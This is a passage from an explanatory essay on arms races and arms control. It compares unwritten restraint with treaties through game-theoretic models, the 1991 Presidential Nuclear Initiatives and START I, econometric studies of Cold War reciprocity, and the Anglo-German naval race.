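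The invented race shows how such a triangle works. Over ten years without noise, cuts of 2, 4, 6 and 8 gain 8.9, 13.6, 14.1 and 10.4 against a cautious rival. If the state puts the chance of deadlock at 60 per cent and divides the rest equally between the other two rules, a cut of 4 is best. At 90 per cent, a cut of 2 is best, and at 96 per cent the state should make no gesture. A cut of 6 is best only when the state is nearly certain that its rival is cautious. A cut of 4 is best over most of the triangle, so the state could be quite wrong about its rival and still choose the best cut.

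Better intelligence about the rival's aims is more useful near the deadlock corner. Crescenzi and colleagues, citing Downs and colleagues, note that domestic pressure for military spending can give a state deadlock preferences. A rival may therefore have these preferences even if its leaders have no plans for conquest. More gestures would not help in that case, but Downs and colleagues thought negotiation might if it linked arms to another issue on which the rival wanted something.

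### How bias hides a gesture

Bias weakens a gesture both when the rival observes it and when the state observes the reply. Suppose, in the same race, that each side overstates the other's yearly additions by 3 missiles. The state cuts its additions from 10 to 4, but the rival estimates 7. A reciprocal rival therefore adds 7, and the state estimates 10. The rival seems not to have responded, even though it has cut its buildup by almost a third.

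If the bias is β, the state will see a reciprocal rival's additions fall below 10 only if its own cut is larger than 2β. With a cautious rival, which answers half of the apparent cut, the state's cut must exceed 3β. When β is 3, the state must cut by more than 6 missiles a year with the reciprocal rival and more than 9 with the cautious one. When β is 4, even a complete halt would not draw a visible reply from the cautious rival. This helps explain why Downs and Rocke judged that more bias than they assumed would make tacit bargaining almost impossible.

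Governments could reduce the harm from a constant bias by looking for gestures in the change between their successive estimates of a rival's additions, rather than comparing those estimates with an accurate count of their own additions. A government that used to estimate 13 missiles a year and now estimates 7 can see a cut of 6, even though both estimates are 3 too high. This works only if the bias stays the same. Analysts who assume that a rival has moved its production underground will raise their estimate of hidden additions just as the visible ones fall.

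### Rivals that learn and governments that disagree

Crescenzi and colleagues warn that simulation results depend on the modeller's assumptions, and three fixed rules leave out many possible rivals. None of the three includes a rival that pretends to reciprocate while it prepares a breakout, or one that waits to see whether a better offer will follow. A real rival could also learn that each delay brings another concession. A state that plans to repeat its gesture should therefore be wary of making it larger each time.

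The simulation also treats each state as a single decision-maker, whereas Garwin would have needed the support of a divided government. Powers saw no great demand in Washington to give up the MX, a large multiple-warhead missile that Congress had just voted to fund. Saul Mendlovitz, a law professor, thought Garwin's plan would never win enough support unless it was part of a wider movement for demilitarisation. Garwin accepted that the plan would need some negotiated arms control, including a stronger treaty on missile defences and bans on testing space weapons and nuclear explosives.

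Powers also described a conversation with an official who had helped write Presidential Directive 59, a statement of nuclear strategy from the Carter administration. The official said the White House needed the document because Congress would not pay for the MX without a strategy for using it. This account is second-hand and its source is unnamed, but if it is right, officials supported the weapon before they had a reason for having it. Officials in that position might oppose a gesture even if they thought the rival would reciprocate. The rival also has to judge whether a government that offers restraint can persuade its own legislature to continue it.

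In their 1990 book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke extended their theory from slowing arms races to keeping arms agreements in force. The University of Michigan Press, describing the 2025 electronic edition, calls tacit bargaining "especially germane to the problem of treaty maintenance". A state that suspects a treaty partner of cheating can complain, but it also has to decide what to build, and the partner will draw conclusions from that decision. If the treaty breaks down over a false alarm, one side will again have to hold back first, facing a rival that believes it was cheated.

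## When unwritten restraint does better than a treaty, and when it does worse

Rivals that want to stop building weapons can negotiate a treaty, but they usually go on building while they talk. According to the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years of effort. SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, took two and a half years, and its successor, SALT II, took almost seven. Two governments that hold back without a treaty can start at once. Whether that makes unwritten restraint better depends on why treaties take so long and what the negotiations achieve.

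### Holding out for a better deal

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a reason, unrelated to cheating, why states delay cooperation. In its model, two states must agree on one of two deals before they can start to cooperate. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favors a different one. They hold out until one gives in, and both bear the cost of the arms race while they wait. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal.

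Suppose one deal gives the first state x a year and the other gives it only y. The second state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Going without a deal costs the two states c₁ and c₂ a year, and r is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. If neither gives in at the start, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

For example, if the worse deal is worth 1 a year more to a state than no deal, and the better one is worth 2 more, the average delay is five years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and ten years at 5 per cent. The delay is longer at the lower rate because a more patient state gains more from a lasting advantage and loses less by waiting for it. Patience therefore makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. States settle sooner when the arms race is more expensive, because any deal then saves them more. If the two deals are worth 5 and 6 a year more than no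 deal, the average delay at 10 per cent falls to one year.

Fearon also finds that states hold out for less time if the benefits of cooperation will soon disappear. This suggests an advantage for unwritten restraint, which either side can revise later, because a state has less reason to prolong an arms race over terms it expects to revisit. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, an advantage of 1 a year is worth 20 today if it is permanent, but only 4.4 if it lasts five years.

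But disagreement over terms can delay unwritten restraint too. A state with 300 missiles may not accept a freeze while its rival has 400, and may keep building until it catches up, much as a stubborn negotiator holds out for a better deal. This delay is less likely when there is an obvious place to stop, or when existing forces favour neither side by much. Both sides also have less reason to comply with a bargain that neither expects to last.

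The model's results also depend on its assumption that only two deals are possible. When states can propose any compromise, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement and others long delays. Fearon therefore expects costly standoffs in some, but not all, cases where cooperation would benefit both sides.

The model also shows why it is hard to use the historical record to compare treaties with unwritten restraint. States have little reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they don't expect they can enforce, so the negotiations historians study are mostly ones in which cheating seemed manageable. Downs, Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued similarly in 1996 that states make agreements only as demanding as they think they can enforce. A good record of compliance may show that treaties work, or that governments sign treaties that require little of them.

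### When inspections help an attacker

A state that fears secret cheating could ask to send inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even an honest rival often has a reason to refuse. Inspectors who come to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

In their model, state B can try to arm secretly while state A watches. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let S be what the two states together gain from a deal, compared with the punishment that follows detected cheating. Let D be what B would gain by becoming armed, compared with being punished. A deal can keep B honest if

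δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλD − k.

The left side is the most that A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A learns of the cheating. A learns of it either by detecting the attempt or because the attempt succeeds and B reveals its new strength. The right side is B's expected gain from trying to cheat.

A has to detect a larger share of failed attempts when B can arm faster or would gain more from arming. For example, if δ is 0.95, λ is 20 per cent, k is 0.2, S is 4 and D is 10, A has to detect at least 31 per cent of them. That minimum rises to 62 per cent if D is 15, and to 91 per cent if D stays at 10 but B's chance of success doubles.

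Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that monitoring must not give A such a large military advantage that A would rather attack or build than keep the deal. The two requirements lead to three predictions:

- If A's own satellites and spies meet the transparency requirement, the states can limit arms without inspections.
- If only inspections can meet it, and B can safely allow them, the states will make a deal with inspections.
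- If the inspections A needs would put B in too much danger, there will be no deal.

If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was for B to cheat. A might still be slow to answer a breakout, but with perfect monitoring it would be no slower than without the deal.

Coe and Vaynman find all three outcomes in the historical record. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers would almost certainly notice one under construction. They did not agree to limit armies or air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. Proposals to freeze nuclear forces failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easier to count.

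The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an example of a deal with inspections. It banned a class of mobile missiles that were hard for satellites to track. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them itself. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

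The INF case fits the model, but it can also be read another way. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A government that has come to want an agreement more may also be more willing to believe that inspections are safe, and it is hard to tell the change in what it wants from the change in what it believes.

Iraq shows how misleading a refusal to cooperate with inspectors can be. After the Gulf War of 1991, the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after the programmes had stopped. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but it was weak evidence if Saddam would have obstructed inspectors even with no weapons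 to hide.

Unwritten restraint avoids the danger of letting inspectors in, but it still has to meet the transparency requirement. If A's own intelligence is too poor to support a treaty without inspections, it is too poor to support an unwritten bargain on the same weapons. The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make any deal harder to keep, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

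### Adelman's case for doing without agreements

In the 1984 paper from his office, Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Reagan, proposed adding "arms control without agreements" to the traditional kind. He gave several reasons to be disappointed with treaties. One was that the weapons easiest to verify are often not the ones that matter most. SALT I and SALT II limited missile launchers, which satellites can count, but encouraged each side to put more warheads on every launcher. That made each launcher a more valuable target and increased the temptation to strike first. While the superpowers were signing three agreements on strategic weapons, the number of American missile warheads doubled and the Soviet number quadrupled.

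Adelman also thought treaties caused disputes over definitions. SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, but it was hard to say when an improved missile became a new one. He considered the Soviet SS-25 a second new type.

A treaty can force a government that suspects a violation into an awkward choice. In 1979 President Carter said that any Soviet violation of SALT II would be grounds for rejecting the whole treaty. In January 1984 Reagan reported seven violations or probable violations of arms control commitments, and the reaction at home and abroad was muted. Adelman did not think cancelling a treaty was always wise. He argued that if Washington renounced the bans on chemical and biological weapons because other states had broken them, the bans would carry less weight with the violators and with the many states that observed them. Under an unwritten arrangement,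 a government can answer doubtful evidence with a small buildup of its own without publicly accusing its rival of cheating.

Unwritten restraint can also start with a small step that either side can reverse without formal notice. As with Garwin's offer, being able to reverse the step limits a state's possible loss but makes the step less reassuring to its rival, especially if the state could return its stored warheads to service before the rival could respond.

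Adelman pointed out that in 1984 the United States had a quarter fewer nuclear weapons than in 1967, and 75 per cent less explosive power than in 1960. He credited these cuts to modernisation. They show that a state can reduce its arsenal without a treaty, but Washington had not offered them in exchange for Soviet restraint, so they are weak evidence on whether restraint by one side encourages it in the other. Adelman opposed halting American programmes to encourage Moscow, which he compared to a labour union scrapping its strike fund before negotiations. A government that took his advice could match Soviet restraint but could not make an opening gesture like Garwin's.

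He also had political reasons to play down treaties, since critics had attacked Reagan as the first president in 20 years not to conclude an arms accord. The New York Review of Books said the version published in *Foreign Affairs* that winter was one of two articles that seemed part of a campaign for a new approach before talks with the Soviet foreign minister. Several of his complaints about treaties, including the difficulty of counting some warheads, would also apply to unwritten restraint.

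### What a treaty adds

A treaty's definitions cause arguments, but without them the two sides may not know what they are arguing about. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a radar the size of several football fields near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Everyone could see it, so better intelligence about its size would not have settled the argument over it. The radar mattered because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted where each side could put such radars. In 1989 the Soviet government conceded that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. Under an unwritten arrangement on missile defences, Moscow could have said that it had never agreed to any limit on radars.

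Inspections make the estimates more accurate. In the earlier trigger model, a rival considered a buildup equal to two standard errors, and a threshold of 2.5 standard errors deterred gains of up to 2.6. If inspections halve the standard error, the same buildup equals four standard errors. A threshold of 2.5 new standard errors then detects the buildup 93 per cent of the time instead of 31 per cent, and deters gains of up to 7.9. False alarms remain as rare as before. Inspectors who count missiles in person can also correct a bias that all the analysts at home share.

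A treaty can also give the two sides somewhere to discuss suspicious evidence before they respond to it. The United States and the Soviet Union used a standing consultative body for this, although Adelman thought its deliberations were not enough on their own. If B could ask A about a strange estimate before reacting to it, the two might avoid the conflict trap in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. But a cheater could learn from the questions what it needs to hide better.

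### What talk can do on its own

Without a world court to enforce it, a treaty is only a set of promises. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) asked whether such promises make any difference. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not its rival's. A state loses d if only its rival has the weapon, and gains μ, before subtracting c, if only it has the weapon.

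| Payoff to a state with cost c | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −d |
| It builds | μ − c | −c |

A state whose cost is below μ is aggressive, and the rest are security seekers. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, d is 10 and μ is 0.08, so that 1 per cent of states are aggressive. A security seeker with a cost of 0.1 would rather not build, but a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 is enough to change its mind. Once security seekers like this one build too, the share of states building rises to 2.2 per cent. The higher risk leads states with slightly higher costs to build, which raises the share to 3.8 per cent. By the fourteenth step every state builds, even though there is a 98 per cent chance that neither rival is aggressive.

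This chain reaction requires states at every level of reluctance. The share of states with costs below any given c must be at least c/d. If every security seeker in the example had a cost between 6 and 8, each would build only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to build, and the 1 per cent of aggressive states would not be enough to make it build. The race therefore depends both on the existence of aggressive states and on how unsure each state is of its rival's reluctance to arm.

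Baliga and Sjöström then let each state send a message, conciliatory or aggressive, before it decides. Lying costs nothing, and every state wants its rival to hold back, so it might seem that all of them would send whichever message sounded most reassuring. But there is an equilibrium in which the messages are informative:

- States that are very reluctant to arm send the conciliatory message and mean it.
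- States that are very willing to arm send it too, because they hope to build while the rival holds back.
- States in between send the aggressive message. They are willing enough to arm that they do not want to risk trusting a rival that might be lying.

If both messages are aggressive, both states hold back, because each now knows that the other is not a state that always arms. If only one is aggressive, both build. If both are conciliatory, the reluctant states hold back, because the states in between have identified themselves. Without those states, the chain reaction cannot spread from the states most willing to arm to the most reluctant.

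The next table applies these conditions to the same example, changing only μ and therefore the share of aggressive states.

| Share of states that are aggressive | Chance that neither builds, without messages | Chance that neither builds, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 95% |

Talk can therefore prevent most arms races that would otherwise be certain, but it prevents nearly all of them only if aggressive states are very rare. It can also hurt a reluctant state, which sometimes holds back against a rival that lied. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. Hitler signed it without intending to keep it. There is also always an equilibrium in which each state ignores whatever the other says.

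The messages help because the states are unsure of each other's preferences. Baliga and Sjöström say that talk cannot solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system. Two governments that rely on unwritten restraint could therefore benefit from talking about their aims, but neither will learn from those talks how many missiles the other has.

### Making a claim the rival can see

In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studied the opposite case, in which both sides know each other's preferences but one cannot clearly see what the other has done. One player, the claimant, takes a share of something worth 1 in total, and can even take more than the whole. The responder sees the claim with some error and either accepts it or starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing. A state that builds on disputed islands is a claimant of this kind, since its rival may be unable to tell whether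 a new installation is civilian or military.

In any equilibrium where the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant takes just enough to leave the responder indifferent between accepting and fighting. The responder must still fight when the claim looks large enough, or the claimant would take more. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of conflict in such an equilibrium is at least 4.5 per cent. This minimum rises to 13 per cent at a standard deviation of 0.25 and 30 per cent at 0.5. Both sides would be better off if the claimant took slightly less and could prove it. Saying so without proof does not help, because a claimant that had taken more would say the same.

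When the two sides take turns making claims, each does better if its rival sees its claims more precisely and if it sees the rival's claims less precisely. A state that wants good terms from unwritten restraint should therefore make its own limits easy to see, for example by stopping at a round number or closing a production line in view of satellites. This does not contradict Coe and Vaynman, because a state can gain by showing how many missiles it has but lose by showing where they are vulnerable. The finding also gives a state a reason not to look too closely at its rival's claims, which could be dangerous if the rival is preparing a breakout.

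In a repeated version of the game, the threat of conflict can deter excessive claims if the claimant knows what the responder saw and the evidence is good enough. If the responder keeps its evidence to itself, deterrence is impossible under a large class of strategies, although patient players can still make conflict rare. Unwritten restraint tends to resemble this second case, because intelligence agencies usually keep their evidence secret. Treaty partners that exchange data and accept joint inspections come closer to the first.

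### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives and START I

The United States and the Soviet Union used both a treaty and unwritten restraint in 1991. On 31 July, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, and challenged Moscow to do the same. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal". Gorbachev replied with Soviet cuts on 5 October. Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, answered the next day.

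| | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Time to agree | 8 days from Bush's first speech to Gorbachev's reply | 9 years from the first talks to signature |
| Start of obligations | No legal obligations; each side began on its own | December 1994 |
| Weapons covered | Mostly tactical warheads | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads assigned to them |
| Size | Perhaps 17,000 warheads withdrawn | From just over 10,000 warheads a side to 6,000, under the treaty's counting rules |
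| Verification | None agreed | Data exchanges, inspections and permanent monitoring of some missile factories |

The figure of 17,000 comes from NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, which calls these the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date. According to Koch, the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, its largest numerical fall in so short a time. START I came into force only at the end of that period. Some of the fall would probably have happened without the initiatives, because the United States was also retiring old weapons and preparing for START I.

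The initiatives were quick partly because few people had to agree. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, report that small teams prepared the policy in both capitals, and that Washington left the State Department out until the last moment. Each government also chose its own cuts, so they did not have to settle which of them had the better deal. Fearon's model suggests that unwritten restraint has this advantage. START I took longer partly because of a Soviet walkout from the talks in 1983 and years of disagreement over missile defence.

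But 1991 was an unusually favourable time for unwritten restraint. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons, and Sokov and Potter say the two governments had much the same reasons for acting. If both already wanted to get rid of these weapons, the exchange shows that a public challenge can speed up cuts. It is weaker evidence that restraint can change the mind of a rival that wants to keep building.

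The treaties also made the initiatives safer. Inspectors had been visiting missile sites under the INF Treaty since 1988, and START I was about to limit the weapons that mattered most to the nuclear balance. A few thousand hidden artillery shells would not have given either country a decisive advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the temptation to cheat was low enough for unwritten restraint to work even though each side saw very little. A treaty on the same warheads would have required inspectors to enter military storage sites, where they could have learned much more than the treaty required.

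Both sides accepted more doubt in return. According to Sokov and Potter, civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping many warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and Washington did not decide to retire them until 2010. The United States could therefore have reversed part of its cut for almost 20 years. NTI notes that the pledges were political, not legal, and that compliance is hard to establish without verification. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to keep all of its pledges. They have no agreed count to prove this, and Russia cannot disprove it without opening its storage sites. Under START I, a similar suspicion about missiles could have led to an inspection.

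As East and West cut their forces without agreements, some arms control specialists in Washington began to wonder whether their work was still needed. Bunn argued in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that it was. The initiatives support him in one respect. Restraint on tactical weapons was easiest while relations were good, which was also when a treaty on them would have been easiest to get. By the time Washington had serious doubts about Russian compliance, Moscow had less reason to let inspectors in.

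### Which method suits which rivals

The success of unwritten restraint depends most on how well each side can see the other's weapons from outside. If the weapons are large, slow to build and easy to distinguish from civilian goods, unwritten restraint can work about as well as a treaty without inspections, and it can start sooner. It works best when the limit is also simple. Two states can arrive at "no gas" without talking, but they would struggle to agree tacitly on how many warheads to count for each bomber.

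A treaty is better than unwritten restraint when outside intelligence is poor but inspectors could check compliance without learning much else. This is especially true when forces are small or there is little time to respond, because an undetected buildup could then be decisive. A treaty still takes years to negotiate, but the two sides can reduce the harm from that delay by holding back informally while they talk. A state that does so has to watch for a rival that prolongs the talks to keep building.

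If outside intelligence is poor and inspections are dangerous, unwritten restraint suits only weapons that would give a cheater little advantage, as in 1991. For weapons that could allow a breakout, neither unwritten restraint nor a treaty is safe. The rivals can try to design an inspection that reveals less, as the INF negotiators did with their sensor, or wait for technology that lets them see more from outside.

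Rivals can also follow a written treaty without relying on the law to enforce it. The United States never ratified SALT II, but it said it would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and it stayed within the limits until late 1986. The negotiators had already defined what to count, and each government decided for itself whether the other's conduct justified continuing.

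## What past arms races show about how states respond

Exact matching, proportional replies and thresholds all assume that a state builds in response to what it sees its rival build. Researchers have tested that assumption since the 1970s, mostly on the Cold War, and have found weak support for it. Historians with access to government papers have found clearer evidence that states reacted to their rivals, though often to weapons the rival never built.

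### Looking for a reaction in the data

To test Richardson's equations, a researcher usually takes yearly figures for military spending and estimates something like this:

change in x this year = k × (y last year) − a × (x last year) + g + error

If states react to their rivals' arms as Richardson supposed, k, which measures the strength of that reaction, should be clearly above zero. Crescenzi and colleagues conclude that his model and others that imply reciprocity lack strong empirical support. They tabulate 13 studies of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, some of which also cover China. Four studies found reciprocity to be a general norm, five found it in only some of the states, and four found none.

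The studies measured different things. In 1981 Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward compared the military spending of the three powers and found no reciprocity. A year later Ward found that cooperative acts tended to bring cooperative responses, and hostile acts hostile ones. Many of the findings of reciprocity come from events data like Ward's, in which coders score reports of what governments said and did to each other. A government can answer a harsh speech with another within days and with almost no effort or expense, so reciprocity in these scores is weak evidence that states respond to a rival's missiles by building their own.

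Events data offer some hints about how states respond to each other. Ward found that exchanges of hostility were more routine than exchanges of cooperation, which is discouraging for a state considering an opening gesture. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman (1990) found that none of the three powers became more cooperative after hostile treatment, so pressure does not seem to have worked either. James Lebovic (2003) measured how much hostility each superpower would tolerate before it stopped cooperating. Both tolerated more when cooperation had come first, and the United States tolerated more than the Soviet Union. This looks more like a threshold response than exact matching, with the threshold depending on the state of relations.

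Sheen Rajmaira and Ward (1990) disputed the evidence for quick reactions. They found that each superpower's behaviour depended mainly on its own past behaviour, and that the two drifted together over the long run, returning to a normal level of hostility after each crisis. Both findings can be true of states that respond slowly. A state that closes a tenth of the remaining gap with its rival each year looks almost unresponsive in any one year, but after ten years it has closed 65 per cent of the original gap.

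### How budgets hide or imitate a reaction

A government's military budget depends heavily on last year's budget, on tax revenue and on contracts it has already signed. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, discuss several problems in estimating how rivals react to each other. The most basic is identification, which means working out whether the true reaction could be estimated from the data at all.

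Suppose two countries each start by spending 100 and raise their spending by 5 per cent a year for purely domestic reasons. Richardson's equation fits their spending perfectly whenever k, the strength of each country's reaction to the other, exceeds a, the restraining effect of cost, by 0.05. For example, k could be 0.05 and a could be 0, or k could be 0.55 and a could be 0.5, which would mean that each country reacts strongly to the other and is also strongly restrained by cost. More years of the same data would not narrow down the values, so a researcher could easily report an arms race between countries that ignore each other.

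Spending also tends to drift, because a rise in one year carries over into later years, and two unrelated series that drift can look related. Economists therefore check whether the series are cointegrated, meaning that each drifts but some combination of the two keeps returning to a stable value. Some studies of India and Pakistan have found this long-run link. Cointegration is better evidence of an arms race than simple correlation, though a shared outside cause could also produce it.

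Researchers also test whether a country's past spending helps predict its rival's spending, after accounting for the rival's own past spending. *Arms races in the developing world* (2002) applied causality tests to pairs of potential adversaries. Some pairs appeared to be in a race. In others, each country's spending was independent of the other's, so it presumably had causes other than the supposed threat from its rival.

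Data on arms spending can also miss a real reaction. If a rival announces that it will start building four ships a year for the next four years, a government can plan for all 16 at once. Its yearly budgets will then show no response to yearly changes in the rival's programme, because the programme stays the same each year. A government may also respond in another area of policy, which a study of weapons alone would miss. Crescenzi and colleagues report William Dixon's 1986 finding that the United States often responded to Soviet military acts in this way.

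Errors in the researcher's own figures shrink the estimated reaction further. If a rival's true spending and the errors in the published figures have the same standard deviation, a simple regression will show about half the real reaction. Soviet military spending was secret, so this was a serious problem in Cold War studies. Reactions may also change over time. Goldstein found that the United States reciprocated consistently at first and less consistently later, while the Soviet Union did the reverse. A single estimate for the whole Cold War averages these periods together.

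Weak results are therefore poor evidence that states ignore each other. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) still describes arms races as apparently pervasive.

### Britain and Germany, 1906–1914

The Anglo-German naval race shows that a strong reaction can be almost invisible in yearly figures. Germany's naval secretary, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, began building a battle fleet in 1898. According to Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, Tirpitz used Navy Laws to fix the number of ships Germany would start each year, and wanted a programme that the German parliament could not legally cut. He opposed negotiating with Britain until the fleet was complete. Britain had no such law and voted money for ships every year. The Liberals who won the 1906 election wanted to spend less on arms and more on social programmes.

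The table counts the capital ships (dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers) in each year's programme. It leaves out two ships that Australia and New Zealand paid for, and includes one German cruiser that historians classify differently.

| Budget year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
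| 1912–13 | 5 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.16. It rises to 0.43 if each British programme is compared with the German one of the year before, but with seven pairs of figures, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about a third of the time. Data on completed ships would make any link even harder to see, because the eight British ships of 1909–10 entered service between July 1911 and February 1913. Yet the cabinet quarrelled for months over how to answer Germany, and then quadrupled the British programme. The German programme was the same size as the year before, but Britain had changed its estimate of how soon the German ships would be ready.

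#### What Britain believed in 1909

The British Admiralty had assumed that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. By early 1909 it expected 17 and thought 21 possible, when Britain would have 18. Germany actually had ten. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the Admiralty based its overestimate on mostly accurate reports.

From October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had placed contracts for two ships about six months early. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers, went to check. When the Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw work under way on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. He also reported that the arms maker Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, used in armour and heavy guns, for half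 a year's work. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a whole year.

In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted that he had promised two shipbuilding contracts early, which he said was to get a better price. The Admiralty wrongly inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. Its director of naval intelligence thought Germany could complete them in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. British visitors had seen the excellent yards and gun factories, but not the late design changes, the failed inspections or the slow deliveries from a combine that had a near monopoly on armour. Several informants agreed, but none supplied these missing facts, so their agreement did not correct the bias.

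The Admiralty also had a harmless explanation for the early contracts. The previous attaché, Philip Dumas, later said he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep men employed during a slump. His account is supported by a letter that Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, wrote ten days after the two met. If Germany would have placed the contracts early even without a hostile plan, they were weak evidence of one. Britain itself had started the battleship *Collingwood* two months before the budget year that paid for her.

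Reports about German industry had not been enough to cause alarm. In Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates, the navy minister Reginald McKenna tells the House of Commons that the Admiralty knew in the winter of 1907–08 that Krupp and the shipyards were expanding. He says Germany needed the expansion for its published programme, and that the Admiralty had seen no sign at the time that Germany intended to build ahead of schedule. The early contracts appeared to show that intention.

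Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get more money. Seligmann disagrees, because officers made the same claims in private letters and because in 1913, long after the scare, an internal navy publication repeated the story of the early contracts. The fear seems to have been sincere, although the admirals also wanted ships.

In March 1909 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed that each country let the other's naval attaché inspect its shipyards. Germany refused. Sondhaus attributes this to Tirpitz's wish to hide the design of his ships, not their number. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this kind of refusal from an honest state. Tirpitz also told a parliamentary committee that Germany would have no more than 13 ships in 1912, and would not have them until late in the year. The British Conservative press ridiculed the prime minister, H. H. Asquith,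 for repeating this assurance. The assurance might have had more effect in January, but Tirpitz had let the rumour continue while he waited to see what Britain would do.

#### Which reply rule Britain followed

Exact matching would have given Britain four ships in 1909–10. Asquith's cabinet instead chose four ships, plus four more if German pressure made them necessary, a plan that resembles a threshold response with a second stage. The second stage did not depend on the feared German acceleration. The government asked for the extra ships in July, after Tirpitz had denied the acceleration, partly because Germany had offered no settlement and partly because Austria-Hungary and Italy were also planning dreadnoughts.

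Domestic politics also affected the size of Britain's response. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who wanted money for social programmes, tried to hold the number of new dreadnoughts to four, while the Conservative opposition demanded eight. British shipyards were short of work, and McKenna estimated that one dreadnought would employ about 7,000 men for two years. Intelligence may have convinced the cabinet that it had to respond, but it did not set the number at eight.

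Over the longer run, Britain responded in proportion to the whole German fleet. In April 1909 the Admiralty adopted a standard of 60 per cent more capital ships than Germany, which corresponds to k = 1.6. Tirpitz's plan relied on a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, which many naval strategists thought would have an even chance in battle. These targets were incompatible. Since 1.6 × 2/3 is about 1.07, each full round of replies would have called for fleets about 7 per cent larger than the last.

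That spiral did not develop, because Germany hardly reacted to the number of ships Britain started. It raised its programme to four ships as Britain cut back to two, and kept it at four after Britain went up to eight. Britain made the cuts to save money, not as an offer to Germany, so they do not show that a deliberate gesture would have failed. But they gave Tirpitz a chance to slow down, and he did not take it. In 1909 his government was struggling to pay for the ships it had already planned, and the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, resigned after parliament rejected his tax reform. By the spring of 1911 Britain had 27 capital ships built or under construction against Germany's 17. Britain's response to the false alarm had been expensive, but it had also given Britain a lead that Germany could not close.

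By the end of 1909 the British and German navies had nearly agreed on numbers. Tirpitz would accept 15 British ships for every ten German ones, and the Admiralty wanted 16. Sondhaus argues that politics prevented a deal, because Germany wanted a British promise of neutrality in a European war and Britain wanted a naval agreement without that condition. More accurate intelligence could not have settled that dispute. Sondhaus also concludes that Britain's commitment to winning the race made war inevitable, but that is much harder to establish from a study of two years of shipbuilding.

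### Races that ended without war

Downs and colleagues took their examples from arms races that did not lead to war, and list eight from the work of the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The list includes the Anglo-German race, with an end date of 1912, although the two countries were at war two years later. The list is useful for studying how rivals slow down, but it cannot show whether arms races cause wars because it includes only races that did not end in war. Downs and colleagues note that Michael Wallace found a close connection between arms races and war, and that later analysis cast serious doubt on his finding.

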